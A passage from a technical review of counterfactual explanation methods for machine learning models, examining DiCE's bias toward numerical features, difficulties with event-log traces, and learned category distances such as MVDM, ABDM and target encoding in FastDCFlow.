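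By contrast, the share of numerical features that DiCE changed moved by less than three percentage points on every dataset. Both studies calculate this share over valid counterfactuals only, which could have distorted the 2024 figure for Adult, where 15% of queries had none. But in the 2026 study every query had a valid counterfactual, and DiCE still changed only 1.1% of the categorical features, or about one for every eleven counterfactuals, so leaving out the failures does not explain the imbalance on Adult.

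Wachter's method changed no categories in 2026 either, because the implementation adjusts only numerical features. The result is therefore not evidence about whether gradients can change a category. Fixed categories also don't explain all of the method's failures. Its validity averaged 86% and was lowest, at 66%, on MAGIC, a dataset with only numerical features.

### What the feature counts leave out

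A count of changed features includes numerical changes of any size, but includes a categorical feature only when one category replaces another. On Credit Default in 2026, DiCE changed 90% of the numerical features but moved them by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. Many of those changes must have been too small to matter to an applicant. On Adult the average was 2.6 standard deviations, so DiCE did rely heavily on numerical features there.

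Many gradient-based methods encourage sparsity by penalising the total size of the changes, but this rarely leaves a numerical feature unchanged. This is Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's main argument for their method, which decides whether to change each feature. It changed 29% of the numerical features, though its validity was 94% and it changed 39% of the categorical features.

TABCF, which Panagiotou and colleagues designed to remove the bias, still changed 85% of numerical features on the four mixed datasets in the 2026 comparison, about the same as DiCE's 84%. But it changed 46% of categorical features, compared with 14.5% for DiCE. TABCF therefore mostly added categorical changes to the numerical ones instead of replacing them. An applicant may not find this an improvement, since each counterfactual requires more changes.

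Adult was the exception, with TABCF changing only 51% of the numerical features. Panagiotou and colleagues also chose Adult for their 2024 count of feature use, but their tables allow the same calculation for other datasets. On Adult, numerical features made up about 45% of TABCF's changes and about 95% of DiCE's, which is close to the 94% they report. On Credit Default, the shares were nearly the same, at 80% for TABCF and 82% for DiCE.

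### Which DiCE did the studies run?

The name "DiCE" covers several algorithms, and researchers choose among them for practical reasons. *GLANCE* (2024) uses the random search, which changes randomly chosen features and checks the model's prediction. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) uses the genetic search, which did much better than the other options in preliminary tests. Neither search uses gradients, and both papers label their results simply "DiCE".

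The current code in the DiCE library defaults to random sampling, but a README for DiCE lists the gradient search as the default for deep learning models. Someone who relied on the README could believe they had tested the gradient search when they had not.

Several clues suggest that CARLA calls the gradient search in the 2024 and 2026 comparisons. Pawelczyk and colleagues list DiCE as gradient-based and tuned its proximity and diversity weights, which belong to the gradient objective. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi describe a penalty on one-hot vectors and a step that picks the largest value. The strongest clue is the 2024 plot of a category moving over gradient steps, because random sampling has no such steps.

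The running times also suggest that DiCE used random sampling rather than gradient search. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that DiCE took 0.13 seconds per counterfactual for the neural network on Adult, using a laptop processor. Its gradient search runs for at least 500 steps by default, which would leave about a quarter of a millisecond per step. In the same test, REVISE, which uses gradients to search a latent space, took 8.33 seconds for about 1,500 steps, or more than 5 milliseconds per step. REVISE does more work at each step, and CARLA could have lowered DiCE's minimum number of steps, but a roughly twentyfold gap is hard to explain that way.

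The 2026 study also includes a test on pictures of faces, with six numerical features such as age, hair and smile. In its examples, DiCE changed a single feature by a large amount. A random search can do this, whereas a gradient search tends to change every feature that affects the prediction. But DiCE's clean-up step could also have produced this result by restoring the other features afterwards.

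These clues don't establish which search either comparison ran. Neither comparison states it, and CARLA's documentation lists DiCE without naming a search. The code for the 2024 study installs its own local copies of DiCE and CARLA, so even the public version of CARLA might not match what that study used. The two comparisons may also have run different searches, which could explain why validity on Adult rose from 85% to 100%.

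### What this means for the cause of the bias

If the comparisons used random sampling, the penalty and the rounding of relaxed vectors can't have caused the imbalance, because a random search has neither. It can still favour numerical features. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured two of DiCE's searches on the same datasets, averaging over five classifiers. Lower scores mean smaller changes:

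| Dataset | Search | Categorical change | Numerical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Random | 0.05 | 1.76 |
| Adult | Genetic | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Portuguese Bank | Random | 0.07 | 1.39 |
| Portuguese Bank | Genetic | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The random search followed the familiar pattern, changing few categorical features and making large changes to numerical ones. The genetic search changed more categories and moved the numbers much less, especially on Adult. The imbalance on this dataset can therefore arise without gradients, and a different search from the same library can avoid much of it.

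Capital gains may explain the random search's results on Adult, a census dataset. Most people in it report none, while a few report very large amounts. If the search draws values evenly across that range, most draws will be far above what a typical person reports, and the SHAP scores suggest that such values can raise the prediction. Few changes of occupation or education would have so large an effect. The search would then find valid counterfactuals by changing capital gains long before it found a change of category that worked.

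If the comparisons did use the gradient search, their results fit the housing and income example but don't show that rounding was responsible. Panagiotou and colleagues didn't run DiCE with and without the penalty, or with and without rounding at every step, to see whether the share of categorical changes differed. The gradient search could also have favoured capital gains for the same reason as the random one, since raising a number to the top of its range is easy when higher values move the prediction toward the desired outcome.

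The mathematics of the relaxed search shows that rounding can undo a categorical change, but it is still unknown how much of the imbalance in these tables comes from rounding. Measuring this would require running DiCE's gradient, random and genetic searches on the same network and queries, with the gradient search run once with `project_iter` set to 0 and once with it set to 1.

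## What goes wrong when the input is a sequence of events?

In the datasets used for those comparisons, every query had the same columns. Process traces have no fixed layout, since one loan application may have four events and another forty. Every event also contains at least one categorical value, so a gradient search can run into the rounding problem at every position in the trace.

### Length and padding

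A neural network for traces usually takes as input an array with one row per position. Its developers fix the number of rows in advance and fill the unused ones with padding, a dummy symbol that means "no event". Gradient descent changes the numbers in the array but not its shape, so it cannot insert or delete a row. It can lengthen a trace only by turning padding into an event, and shorten one only by doing the reverse.

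If the trace A B C D is stored in an array with six positions, the search has to change positions 2, 3 and 4 to delete B, producing A C D followed by padding. Blanking out position 2 alone is a smaller change, but it leaves a gap in the middle of the trace, which never occurs in the training data.

Adding an event can be even harder. Many networks ignore padded positions, so the gradient there is zero and gives the search no information about what an extra event would do.

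Stevens and colleagues handle length by adding an end marker to every trace and ignoring whatever comes after its first appearance. Their counterfactuals for one hospital trace with 19 entries have 16 to 19 entries. But the marker is also a category, and placing it earlier removes all the later events at once. Their method avoids this problem by searching a latent space and using a trained decoder to generate the trace.

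### One insertion can change every position

Suppose the best counterfactual for A B C D has one extra event, X, at the front.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A | B | C | D | padding |
| Counterfactual | X | A | B | C | D |

The edit distance is 1 because a single insertion turns one trace into the other. But the traces differ at every position, so a position-by-position comparison gives a distance of 5.

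Position-by-position comparison is common. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoding with one feature per position, whose value is the activity at that position. The usual distance for categories then adds 1 for each position where the activities differ. On one-hot vectors, each such position adds 2 to the sum of absolute changes, so the insertion gives a distance of 10 before any scaling.

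The trace X B C Y replaces the first and last events of the query. It takes two edits, but it changes only two positions and has a position-wise distance of 4. A search that minimises this distance will therefore choose it over the single insertion.

The distance penalty for an insertion also depends on where the event is added. Adding an event at the end of a 20-event trace changes one position, while adding it at the front can change 21. The search therefore tends to alter the end of a trace, regardless of which events affect the model's prediction. The effect is smaller when events repeat. For example, putting another A in front of A A A A changes only the padding position after the last A.

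Using edit distance in the loss would remove this preference, but the standard edit distance takes only whole-number values, so, like the 0-or-1 distance for categories, it has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. A method can still use it to rank finished traces.

Stevens and colleagues also propose counting the events that two traces share before they first differ. This suits a running application, because nobody can change the events that have already happened. But it is a poor measure of similarity, since A B C D and X A B C D score zero even though they differ by only one added event.

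### More candidates than slopes

With $V$ types of event and $T$ positions, there are $V^T$ possible full-length traces, so 10 activities and 20 positions give $10^{20}$. The number grows much faster when each event also has a resource. *Leveraging Counterfactuals for Prescriptive Process Analytics* (Le, Padella and colleagues, 2025) uses a log of bank account closures with 15 activities and 654 resources, which makes 9,810 possible pairs for a single event and about $9\times10^{19}$ combinations for five events. The log contains 29,194 cases, and therefore at most 29,194 different traces, so nearly all the combinations are sequences that the bank has never recorded.

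Gradient descent is attractive here because it doesn't have to list every candidate trace. With 10 activities and 20 positions, it calculates 200 slopes, one for each number in the array. But each slope describes the effect of a small change to one number while the others stay fixed, and many useful changes to a trace involve several positions at once.

Changing the order of two events is the simplest case. Suppose a clerk checks an applicant's details and then calls the customer, and the model prefers the opposite order. Let $u$ be the share of "call" in the first position and $v$ the share of "check" in the second, and let the model compute

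$$\mathrm{logit}=-1+4uv$$

The query has $u=v=0$ and a logit of −1. Swapping the events gives $u=v=1$ and a logit of 3, a clear approval. The slope for $u$ is $4v$ and the slope for $v$ is $4u$, so both are zero at the query, and a gradient search that starts there never moves. Changing only the first event gives two calls, changing only the second gives two checks, and neither change raises the logit. From a start halfway between the two orders, both slopes are 2, and plain gradient descent on the hinge loss reaches $u=v=0.71$, which rounds to the swapped order.

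Replacing a single event is also harder in a long trace, because the search spreads the change across many positions, as it does across several categorical features. Rounding can then undo the entire change.

### Events depend on each other

A trace made up of ordinary events can still be impossible because of their order. Buliga and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose bank has refused him a loan. In one counterfactual, he submits his documents before he creates the application they belong to. Both events are common in the log, so checking each one separately would not reveal the problem. A distance measure would not reveal it either, because swapping two neighbouring events is a small change. Later methods express ordering rules formally and enforce them during the search.

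The attributes within an event also depend on one another. If the activity changes from checking details to calling the customer, the clerk may have to change too, because the clerk who checks details might not make calls. A relaxed search stores the activity and the clerk in separate one-hot vectors and rounds each on its own. The activity may change enough to round to a new value while the clerk does not, which leaves a call by someone who never makes them. The model may predict approval for this event, but its training data contained no similar ones.

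Le and colleagues face the same problem when they recommend the next step in a running process. Their method changes the next activity and the next resource independently, then discards any pair that never occurs in the log. This works for a single event, but in a longer trace, each event the search changes lowers the chance that every pair is allowed.

Adding an event also means changing times. Suppose a clerk checks an application on Monday at 11:20 and calls the customer on Tuesday at 14:30. If the network reads the time since the previous event, the call's value is 27 hours and 10 minutes. If the counterfactual adds an event on Tuesday at 09:00, the new event's value is 21 hours and 40 minutes, and the call's value must fall to 5 hours and 30 minutes. Nothing makes the search change the call's value to match unless the loss links the two numbers.

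### Models that look up activities

Many sequence models take each activity as an integer instead of a one-hot vector. These models have a table of embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers, one for each activity. When activity 7 occurs, the model copies row 7 of the table and uses it in the rest of the calculation.

The gradient can flow back to the numbers in row 7 but not to the activity number 7 itself, because there is no row 7.3. Software that passes whole numbers to such a model will usually get no gradient for them.

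A common fix is to multiply a one-hot vector by the table. For a real activity this gives the same row as before, so the model doesn't need retraining, and the search can now compute a slope for each number in the vector. But during the search, a vector such as (0.5, 0.5) produces the average of two rows, which may not resemble the row for any real activity, so the rounding problem returns.

### The DiCE4EL experiment

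In *DiCE4EL*, Hsieh, Moreira and Ouyang (2021) tried DiCE on a real event log and then extended the method. They used the Dutch loan log from the 2012 process-mining competition and trained a network to predict the next activity in an unfinished application. The network reads the activities and resources with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one event at a time and carries information forward. A separate part reads the loan amount, which stays the same throughout the application. The network represents each activity as an embedding of 32 numbers and each resource as an embedding of 128. It predicted the next activity with 82% accuracy.

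Few people could follow a counterfactual that explained a whole long application, so the process was divided into stages. The stages are marked by milestones, such as acceptance and approval, taken from the winning entry in the competition. If the model predicts an activity other than a given milestone next, a counterfactual shows what would have to differ in the application so far for the model to predict that milestone.

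Their table of results gives "Not Found" for DiCE and these averages for DiCE4EL:

| What they compared | Euclidean distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| Resources | 2.66 | 8.29 |

Hsieh and colleagues attribute DiCE's failure to the variety of information in event logs and to an endless loop caused by categorical variables. As with their city example, rounding is a more plausible cause than a literal endless loop. The predictor chooses among many activities, while the hinge loss in the original DiCE paper separates only two classes, so they must have adapted DiCE to this task. A fault in that adaptation could also produce "Not Found".

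Elsewhere they write, less absolutely, that on event logs DiCE usually finds either no counterfactual or ones that make no sense for the process. The second outcome means the search did sometimes reach the desired prediction.

### DiCE4EL's four losses

DiCE4EL minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

$$L=w_1L_{\text{class}}+w_2L_{\text{distance}}+w_3L_{\text{category}}+w_4L_{\text{scenario}}$$

The class loss is a hinge loss that pushes the prediction towards the milestone. The distance loss is the Euclidean distance between the candidate and the query. It treats categories as ordinary numbers so that gradient descent can act on them. The category loss keeps the sum of those numbers equal to the sum in the query. A vector halfway between two activities fully satisfies this term, as it does DiCE's penalty.

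The scenario loss, the main addition, compares the candidate with the traces in the training set, which serve as a record of what can happen in the process. A score of 1 means the candidate is likely to be a possible trace. The algorithm keeps recalculating and minimising the four terms until the model predicts the milestone.

DiCE4EL also searches the training set directly. According to Hsieh and colleagues, it finds valid traces that need the fewest changes to the activities or the loan amount, and feeds that information into the loss.

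### A loan example

One of Hsieh and colleagues' queries is an application for $15,500. After the initial steps, two employees have worked in turn on completing the request, and the model predicts that the next activity will be more work on completing it. The researchers ask what would have made the model predict acceptance instead. With the amount fixed, DiCE4EL returns three counterfactuals. The number after each activity identifies the resource, and each counterfactual ends with the milestone.

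| Event | Query | Counterfactual 1 | Counterfactual 2 | Counterfactual 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted, 112 | Submitted, 112 | Submitted, 112 | Submitted, 112 |
| 2 | Partly submitted, 112 | Partly submitted, 112 | Partly submitted, 112 | Partly submitted, 112 |
| 3 | Preaccepted, 112 | Preaccepted, 112 | Preaccepted, 10910 | Preaccepted, 10910 |
| 4 | Complete request, 11180 | Accepted, 10931 | Complete request, 10912 | Handling leads, 10910 |
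| 5 | Complete request, 11201 | (none) | Accepted, 10912 | Accepted, 10932 |

In the first counterfactual, the application goes straight from preacceptance to acceptance by employee 10931. An analyst can learn from this that the model associates acceptance with applications that skip the request for more information. The counterfactual can't help with the current application, because two employees have already worked on that request.

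The three counterfactuals are only one or two activity edits from the query, much closer than the average of 5.4. In another example, the first counterfactual keeps every activity before the milestone the same and changes only the employee who accepted the application, from 10939 to 10931. The model may have learned that certain employees tend to handle certain kinds of application. A bank that reassigned work on this basis would be treating a correlation as a cause.

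### How strong is the evidence?

The experiment covers one log and one network. Hsieh and colleagues show three queries in detail, all for $15,500, and don't report how many queries they averaged over or how many times DiCE failed. They also don't give the settings they used for DiCE, such as its learning rate, which can determine whether it finds a counterfactual.

The paper concludes from the average distances that DiCE4EL found the closest counterfactual to each query, but averages can't establish this without the distance to the best alternative. An edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer of the two traces, so the resource figure of 8.3 means that the traces were often longer than the five-event query in the example. Without knowing their typical length, it is hard to tell whether 5.4 activity edits is a small change or most of a trace.

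The counterfactuals were checked for plausibility against a process map, a diagram of which activities follow which in the log. This is a reasonable test, but a trace copied from the same log would pass it automatically. One of the three counterfactuals for the approval milestone, with the amount fixed, also raises questions that can't be answered from the map, because it ends with the activity "activated" instead of "approved" and lists no resource for its last eight events.

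### Retrieval or gradients?

DiCE4EL adds a new loss and a search of real traces to DiCE. Hsieh and colleagues didn't test either addition alone, so their results can't show which one solved the problem.

Their examples suggest that much of the counterfactuals' content came from retrieved traces. The counterfactuals differ in length from one another and from the query, which is normal for recorded traces but difficult to produce by gradient descent on a fixed-size array. The loan amounts also look like amounts that customers asked for. In the examples that allow the amount to change, eight of the nine values are whole thousands, such as $25,000 and $14,000, and the ninth is $8,750. Gradient descent on a continuous amount would be more likely to stop at a figure such as $8,731, unless a later step rounded it.

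Later papers describe DiCE4EL in different ways. Stevens and colleagues, who include two of DiCE4EL's three authors, write that it selects candidates from the original data and then updates them by gradient descent. Buliga and colleagues present it as a gradient search with an extra term for feasibility. *CREATED* (2023), which introduces another method for event logs, describes DiCE4EL as mainly changing the attributes of cases and events, and contrasts this with generating sequences that are not in the log.

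Gradient steps could still improve a retrieved trace. The model is wrong about the next activity 18% of the time, so it will not predict acceptance for some recorded traces that did lead to it. A small change to the amount might correct the prediction. But changing an activity or a resource with gradient steps leads to the same rounding problem as before.

A simple baseline would help separate the two contributions. For each query, it would consider the training traces for which the model predicts the milestone and return the one closest to the query by edit distance. This needs no gradients, relaxation or rounding, and every result would be a valid counterfactual that has occurred in practice. If its edit distances matched those of DiCE4EL, the gradient steps would have contributed little to closeness.

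Stevens and colleagues point out that methods that retrieve existing examples depend on the quality and quantity of the data, and that in some logs almost every trace is unique. The nearest suitable trace may then be far from the query. A much closer counterfactual may be possible in the process, but retrieval alone can't produce one that isn't in the log.

### Later tests on other logs

Experiments on other logs give only indirect evidence about DiCE4EL. *Counterfactuals and Ways to Build Them* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2023) evaluated several counterfactual methods on real logs and found that none was clearly best, since each suited particular logs or goals. Stevens and colleagues tested their method on nine logs, but compared it only with a simpler version of itself.

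The most direct later test of DiCE's gradient search on event data is Tirmizi's master's thesis, *Prescriptive Process Analytics using Counterfacts* (2021), which used the library to recommend the next activity and resource in a log of bank account closures. The aim was to avoid the activity "Back-Office Adjustment Requested", which occurred in all 715 test cases. Tirmizi cut each case off partway through, generated counterfactuals with DiCE, and used a separate model to judge whether the best recommendation would avoid the activity.

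| Search | Counterfactuals requested per case | Cases with a valid recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 15 | 35 |
| Gradient | 30 | 11 |
| Genetic | 15 | 121 |
| Genetic | 30 | 97 |
| Random | 50 | 192 |
| Random | 1,000 | 402 |

DiCE's gradient search succeeded in 5% of cases at best, against 56% for the best random search in the same library. This supports the finding that the gradient search does badly on event logs.

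The comparison provides little evidence about insertions or the order of events, because Tirmizi removed both problems by converting each trace into a single row that counts its past events, so every input has the same columns. The gradient search still had to choose among hundreds of resources, which may explain part of the failure. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, because the gradient search ran on a neural network and the other two ran on a random forest, a collection of decision trees.

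Tirmizi writes that the gradient search "gets stuck in an infinite loop", much as Hsieh and colleagues do. Tirmizi stopped each gradient search after 20 minutes, however, so some may have been slow rather than stuck. Requesting more counterfactuals makes each step slower, and Tirmizi says this is why the number of successes fell from 35 to 11. DiCE's all-or-nothing rule for saving backups could also cause such a drop. But running time is the likelier explanation, because the genetic search also found fewer recommendations when more were requested.

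Another method tested in the thesis, from the DiCE library, searches the training data for counterfactuals. It succeeded in only two to four of the 715 cases, and in fewer than five of 1,377 cases in a second log, from Volvo. Tirmizi explains that the method fails if the training data contain no exact solution. A recommendation for a running case has to keep the events that have already happened, and few recorded cases share the same history. DiCE4EL can replace most of a trace, so it has far more recorded traces to choose from, but many of the resulting counterfactuals would require changing past events.

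## Can a better encoding give categories a useful distance?

Most people would call a move from clerical work to sales a smaller change than a move from clerical work to management. One-hot vectors don't encode this difference, so a gradient search treats both moves as equally large. Several methods try to fix this by placing categories on a numerical scale, with similar ones close together.

### Equal distances and invented orders

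Any two different one-hot vectors differ by 1 in exactly two positions, so the Euclidean distance between them is √2, as *Categorical distance correlation under general encodings* (2026) notes. With this encoding, a doctorate is as far from a high school diploma as a bachelor's degree is.

Integer labels put different distances between categories, but for most features the order they impose is artificial, as *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) points out. Education has a real order, but consecutive integers make every step between levels the same size. Uneven labels such as 1, 3 and 6 can correct that if someone knows the right spacing.

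Neither the DiCE paper nor its code accounts for which categories are alike, but the two weight category changes differently relative to numerical ones. In the PyTorch code published by InterpretML, a complete swap from one category to another adds 2 to the distance, and moving a number by one MAD adds 1. The paper averages the numerical distances over the numerical features and the categorical distances over the categorical ones. Its version of Adult has two numerical features and six categorical ones, so moving a number by one MAD adds 1/2 to the numerical average and a swap adds 1/6 to the categorical average. If the search simply adds the two averages, a swap adds a third as much as a one-MAD change, compared with twice as much in the code, so the code discourages categorical changes far more than the published formula does.

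### Distances from the model's predictions

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, proposed learning the distances instead. One of their two options, the Modified Value Distance Metric (MVDM), treats two categories as similar if the model makes similar predictions for the people in them:

$$d(v_1,v_2)=\sum_i\left|\frac{c_1^i}{c_1}-\frac{c_2^i}{c_2}\right|$$

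Here $c_1$ is the number of records in category $v_1$, and $c_1^i$ is the number of those the model places in class $i$. Suppose a bank's model approves 20% of clerical workers, 30% of salespeople and 60% of managers.

| Pair | Difference in approvals | Difference in refusals | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical and sales | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sales and manager | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Clerical and manager | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

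With only two classes, the distance is twice the difference in approval rates, so the jobs fit exactly on a line, with clerical work at 0, sales at 0.2 and management at 0.8.

The search changes this single number instead of a one-hot vector. Before each call to the model, it finds the category nearest to the number and passes that category to the model. An applicant who starts in clerical work becomes a salesperson when the number passes 0.1 and a manager when it passes 0.5. The model never evaluates a mixture of jobs, so the search can't accept a mixture as a valid counterfactual, as DiCE's relaxed search can.

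However, the lookup creates a new problem for gradient descent. The model's output is constant between 0.1 and 0.5, so the true slope there is zero. Seldon, where Van Looveren and Klaise developed the method, replaces the lookup's gradient with a custom one in its *Source code for alibi.explainers.cfproto*. This gives the search an approximate direction, which may not lead to a better category.

### Distances from the other features

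The other option, the Association-Based Distance Metric (ABDM), doesn't use the model and instead compares the people in two categories. For every other feature, it uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how differently the values are distributed in the two categories, then adds up the results. It sorts numerical features into bins first.

Suppose home ownership is the only other feature, and that 50% of clerical workers, 50% of salespeople and 80% of managers own their homes. Seldon's code adds the divergences in both directions, so the distance between salespeople and managers is

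$$0.3\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.3\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}=0.42$$

The distance between clerical workers and salespeople is 0, although the model approves them at different rates. Van Looveren and Klaise warn that ABDM can fail when a category is independent of the other features, and suggest using MVDM in that case.

Rare categories can also distort ABDM. Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.distance* adds $10^{-12}$ to each share to avoid dividing by zero. If 10% of managers fall into an income bin that contains no salespeople, that bin alone adds about 2.5 to the distance, six times as much as home ownership does. A job with few records will have empty bins by chance, so it may look very different from similar jobs.

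ABDM works well on education in the Adult data. Alibi's *Counterfactual explanations with one-hot encoded categorical variables*, a worked example from Seldon's software library, shows the order ABDM learned: dropout, high school graduate, associate degree, bachelor's, master's, professional school and doctorate. ABDM inferred this order from the other features, such as occupation and working hours.

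In the same example, the search explains why a network predicts that someone with an associate degree earns no more than $50,000. Changing the degree to a bachelor's raises the predicted probability of a higher income from 0.29 to 0.62. MVDM leads to the same change, which is reassuring, but the example covers only one person and one feature whose categories have an obvious order.

### How prototypes guide the search

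A prototype is a typical example of a class, and the method adds a term to the loss that pulls the search towards one. If an encoder is available, the prototype is an average of nearby training examples from another class in the encoder's latent space. Otherwise, it is a single nearby record that the model places in another class. In that case the term is

$$\theta\,\lVert x'-\mathrm{proto}\rVert^2$$

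where $\theta$ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose the applicant is a clerical worker, at 0, and the prototype is a manager, at 0.8. The loss also contains the squared distance from the query. With only these two terms and a $\theta$ of 10, the search settles at 0.73, which is closest to management. With a $\theta$ of 1, it settles at 0.4, and the applicant becomes a salesperson.

This version of the term compares positions on the numerical scale, so its slope doesn't depend on the category lookup. It can keep the search moving through a region where the model's output is flat. But it pulls the search towards the job of someone the model approved, possibly for reasons other than their job.

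In Van Looveren and Klaise's tests, prototypes cut the average number of gradient steps in the search from 5,158 to 835 on images of handwritten digits and from 2,752 to 253 on breast cancer data. Neither dataset has categorical features, so these results provide no evidence about the category distances. The paper uses the Adult dataset only to illustrate those distances.

The education example doesn't test the two ideas together either, because it leaves $\theta$ at its default of 0, which means it uses no prototype. Education is the only categorical feature that changes across the five counterfactuals in Alibi's example, and two of the five change only numerical features. It is therefore unclear whether the learned distances reduce feature-type bias.

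### Many categories on one axis

Education levels fit naturally on a line, but the values of many other features don't. For example, three jobs that are equally different from one another form an equilateral triangle, and no line can preserve all three distances.

Seldon's code first places the categories on a two-dimensional map. It chooses one category as a reference and represents every other category by its distance from it. Suppose managers are 4 units from both drivers and cooks, and drivers are 2 units from cooks. The code chooses managers as the reference because they are furthest from the centre of the map. Managers get the number 0, and drivers and cooks both get 4, so the search cannot move from driver to cook, although the model may treat them very differently.

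Exact ties are probably rare in real data. Near-ties are more likely, and they put categories next to each other that have little in common except their distance from the reference. MVDM with two classes avoids this particular problem because its distances already fit on a line, but it can still put unrelated jobs next to each other if the model approves them at similar rates.

Moving along the axis can also take the search through categories that don't help. In the earlier example, a clerical worker has to pass through sales to reach management. Sales looks like a step in the right direction from its approval rate, but that rate is an average over many people. For one applicant, the logits might be −1 in clerical work, −2 in sales and 2 in management. The prediction then gets worse when the search reaches sales, so the search may turn back before it reaches management. A larger step or a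 strong enough pull from a prototype could carry it past sales.

The search may also stop too early. If farmers lie between clerical workers and managers, and the model would approve this applicant as a farmer, the search may return "farmer" as the counterfactual. This would be valid, but an odd recommendation for an office worker.

The scale of each feature matters too. *CFProto*, Seldon's documentation for the method, warns that if one categorical feature has much larger distances than the others, the search will probably leave it unchanged. The `smooth` setting shrinks such differences, but the user has to notice the problem first.

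### Target encoding and FastDCFlow

Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of the training records in it. If 60% of managers in the data repaid their loans, every manager gets 0.6. This is close to MVDM with two classes, except that it uses recorded outcomes instead of the model's predictions.

More importantly, the two methods give the model different inputs. Van Looveren and Klaise convert each number back to a category before calling the model, so they can explain a model already trained on one-hot vectors. With target encoding, the model learns from the averages. If managers and nurses both have an average of 0.6, the model can't distinguish them, so no search can show what would happen if a manager became a nurse.

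Sumiya and Shouno (2024), in *Model-Based Counterfactual Explanations Incorporating Feature Space Attributes for Tabular Data*, use target encoding in a method called FastDCFlow. They object that one-hot encoding puts high school as far from a PhD as from college. After encoding the categories as numbers, they train a normalizing flow, a generative model that converts inputs to points in a latent space and back. To produce counterfactuals, they add random noise to the query's latent point, convert the result back and choose the nearest category for each number.

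They compared the two encodings by training a predictor and a flow on each. They then generated 1,000 counterfactuals for each of 500 queries per dataset. The table shows the average predicted probability of the desired outcome, with the standard deviation across queries.

| Dataset | Queries, one-hot | Counterfactuals, one-hot | Queries, target encoding | Counterfactuals, target encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
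| Adult | 0.13 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |
| Bank | 0.11 | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.75 ± 0.11 |
| Churn | 0.14 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 ± 0.16 |

Sumiya and Shouno prefer the target-encoded results because they vary more between queries. They argue that the one-hot version pushes every query to a similar high prediction, regardless of the query's features. That may be right, but many users would prefer the one-hot version. A loan applicant, for example, needs the prediction to cross the approval threshold. The average target-encoded counterfactual would fall short of a 0.5 threshold on Churn and barely pass it on Adult.

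### FastDCFlow against other methods

FastDCFlow does well in the paper's comparison with other methods. The comparison used 100 queries, with 100 counterfactuals per query. The table includes DiCE and the genetic algorithm GeCo. Distances are in standardised units, and FastDCFlow's times exclude training.

| Dataset | Method | Prediction rose | Distance from query | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
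| Adult | DiCE | 80% | 4.8 | 15 |
| Adult | GeCo | 87% | 1.6 | 25 |
| Adult | FastDCFlow | 99% | 2.4 | 0.01 |
| Bank | DiCE | 98% | 25 | 140 |
| Bank | GeCo | 98% | 2.0 | 39 |
| Bank | FastDCFlow | 97% | 2.8 | 0.01 |
| Churn | DiCE | 77% | 5.8 | 140 |
| Churn | GeCo | 62% | 5.1 | 43 |
| Churn | FastDCFlow | 94% | 3.6 | 0.01 |

Sumiya and Shouno call the third column validity, but it counts any increase in the prediction as a success, even a rise in the probability of approval from 0.10 to 0.11. The paper's measures also treat every feature as continuous, so the scores may include points between two real categories.

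DiCE was also at a disadvantage in the comparison. It ran for 10 iterations, while its code runs at least 500 by default, so its scores may reflect an unfinished search. FastDCFlow's speed advantage is more convincing, because FastDCFlow trains once and then needs no new search for each query. The comparison doesn't test the encoding, though, because every method in it used target-encoded data.

Sumiya and Shouno acknowledge that target encoding can overfit when a category has few records. If only two nurses appear in the data and both repaid their loans, nurses get a score of 1. *Interpretable vs Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection* (2026) uses a common remedy, which mixes each category's average with the overall average. Its smoothing strength of 30 has the same effect as adding 30 records with the overall average to each category. With an overall repayment rate of 70%,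 the nurses' score would fall to (2 + 21)/32, or about 0.72.

That paper compares encodings for detecting fraud, and *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) examines how the encoding of features such as race affects SHAP scores. Neither answers the question for counterfactuals. Answering it is difficult because changing the encoding usually means training a new model. Sumiya and Shouno checked that their one-hot and target-encoded predictors performed about equally well, but two equally accurate models can still disagree about an individual applicant.

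### Changing the update rule instead

Another approach keeps the one-hot vectors and changes how the search updates them. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Generation for Sparse and Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) introduces a loss-based update rule for one-hot features. It also selects subsets of features to change during the search, so that different searches produce different counterfactuals. In experiments on six public datasets, the method found valid and diverse counterfactuals that changed fewer features than those from existing methods. Because the method combines this rule with feature selection, that result alone doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

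### Does a learned distance measure effort?

Mothilal and colleagues objected to distances based on how common a category is because they give little information about how hard a change is. This objection applies equally to distances based on predictions.

MVDM would give dentists and pilots a distance of 0 if the model approved them at the same rate, even though retraining from one job to the other takes years. With two classes, the distance between jobs is twice the difference in their approval rates, so the more a job change improves an applicant's chances, the more the search penalizes it. Target encoding has the same drawback.

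ABDM is a more plausible measure of effort, since people with similar schooling and working hours may find it easier to move into each other's jobs. But all these distances are the same in both directions, so losing a degree counts as the same distance as earning one. One of the counterfactuals in Alibi's example turns a high school graduate into a dropout. That change would lower the model's income prediction, but the person can't undo graduating.

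DiCE and FastDCFlow both let users give each feature its own weight. A high weight on education penalizes every change of degree, possible or not, so it can't allow a move up to a master's while ruling out a return to high school. Making that distinction requires a separate penalty for each pair of categories in each direction, set by someone who knows what the changes involve. Placing the categories along a line can't represent these penalties, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

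## Can relaxed sampling or a learned latent space keep gradients useful?

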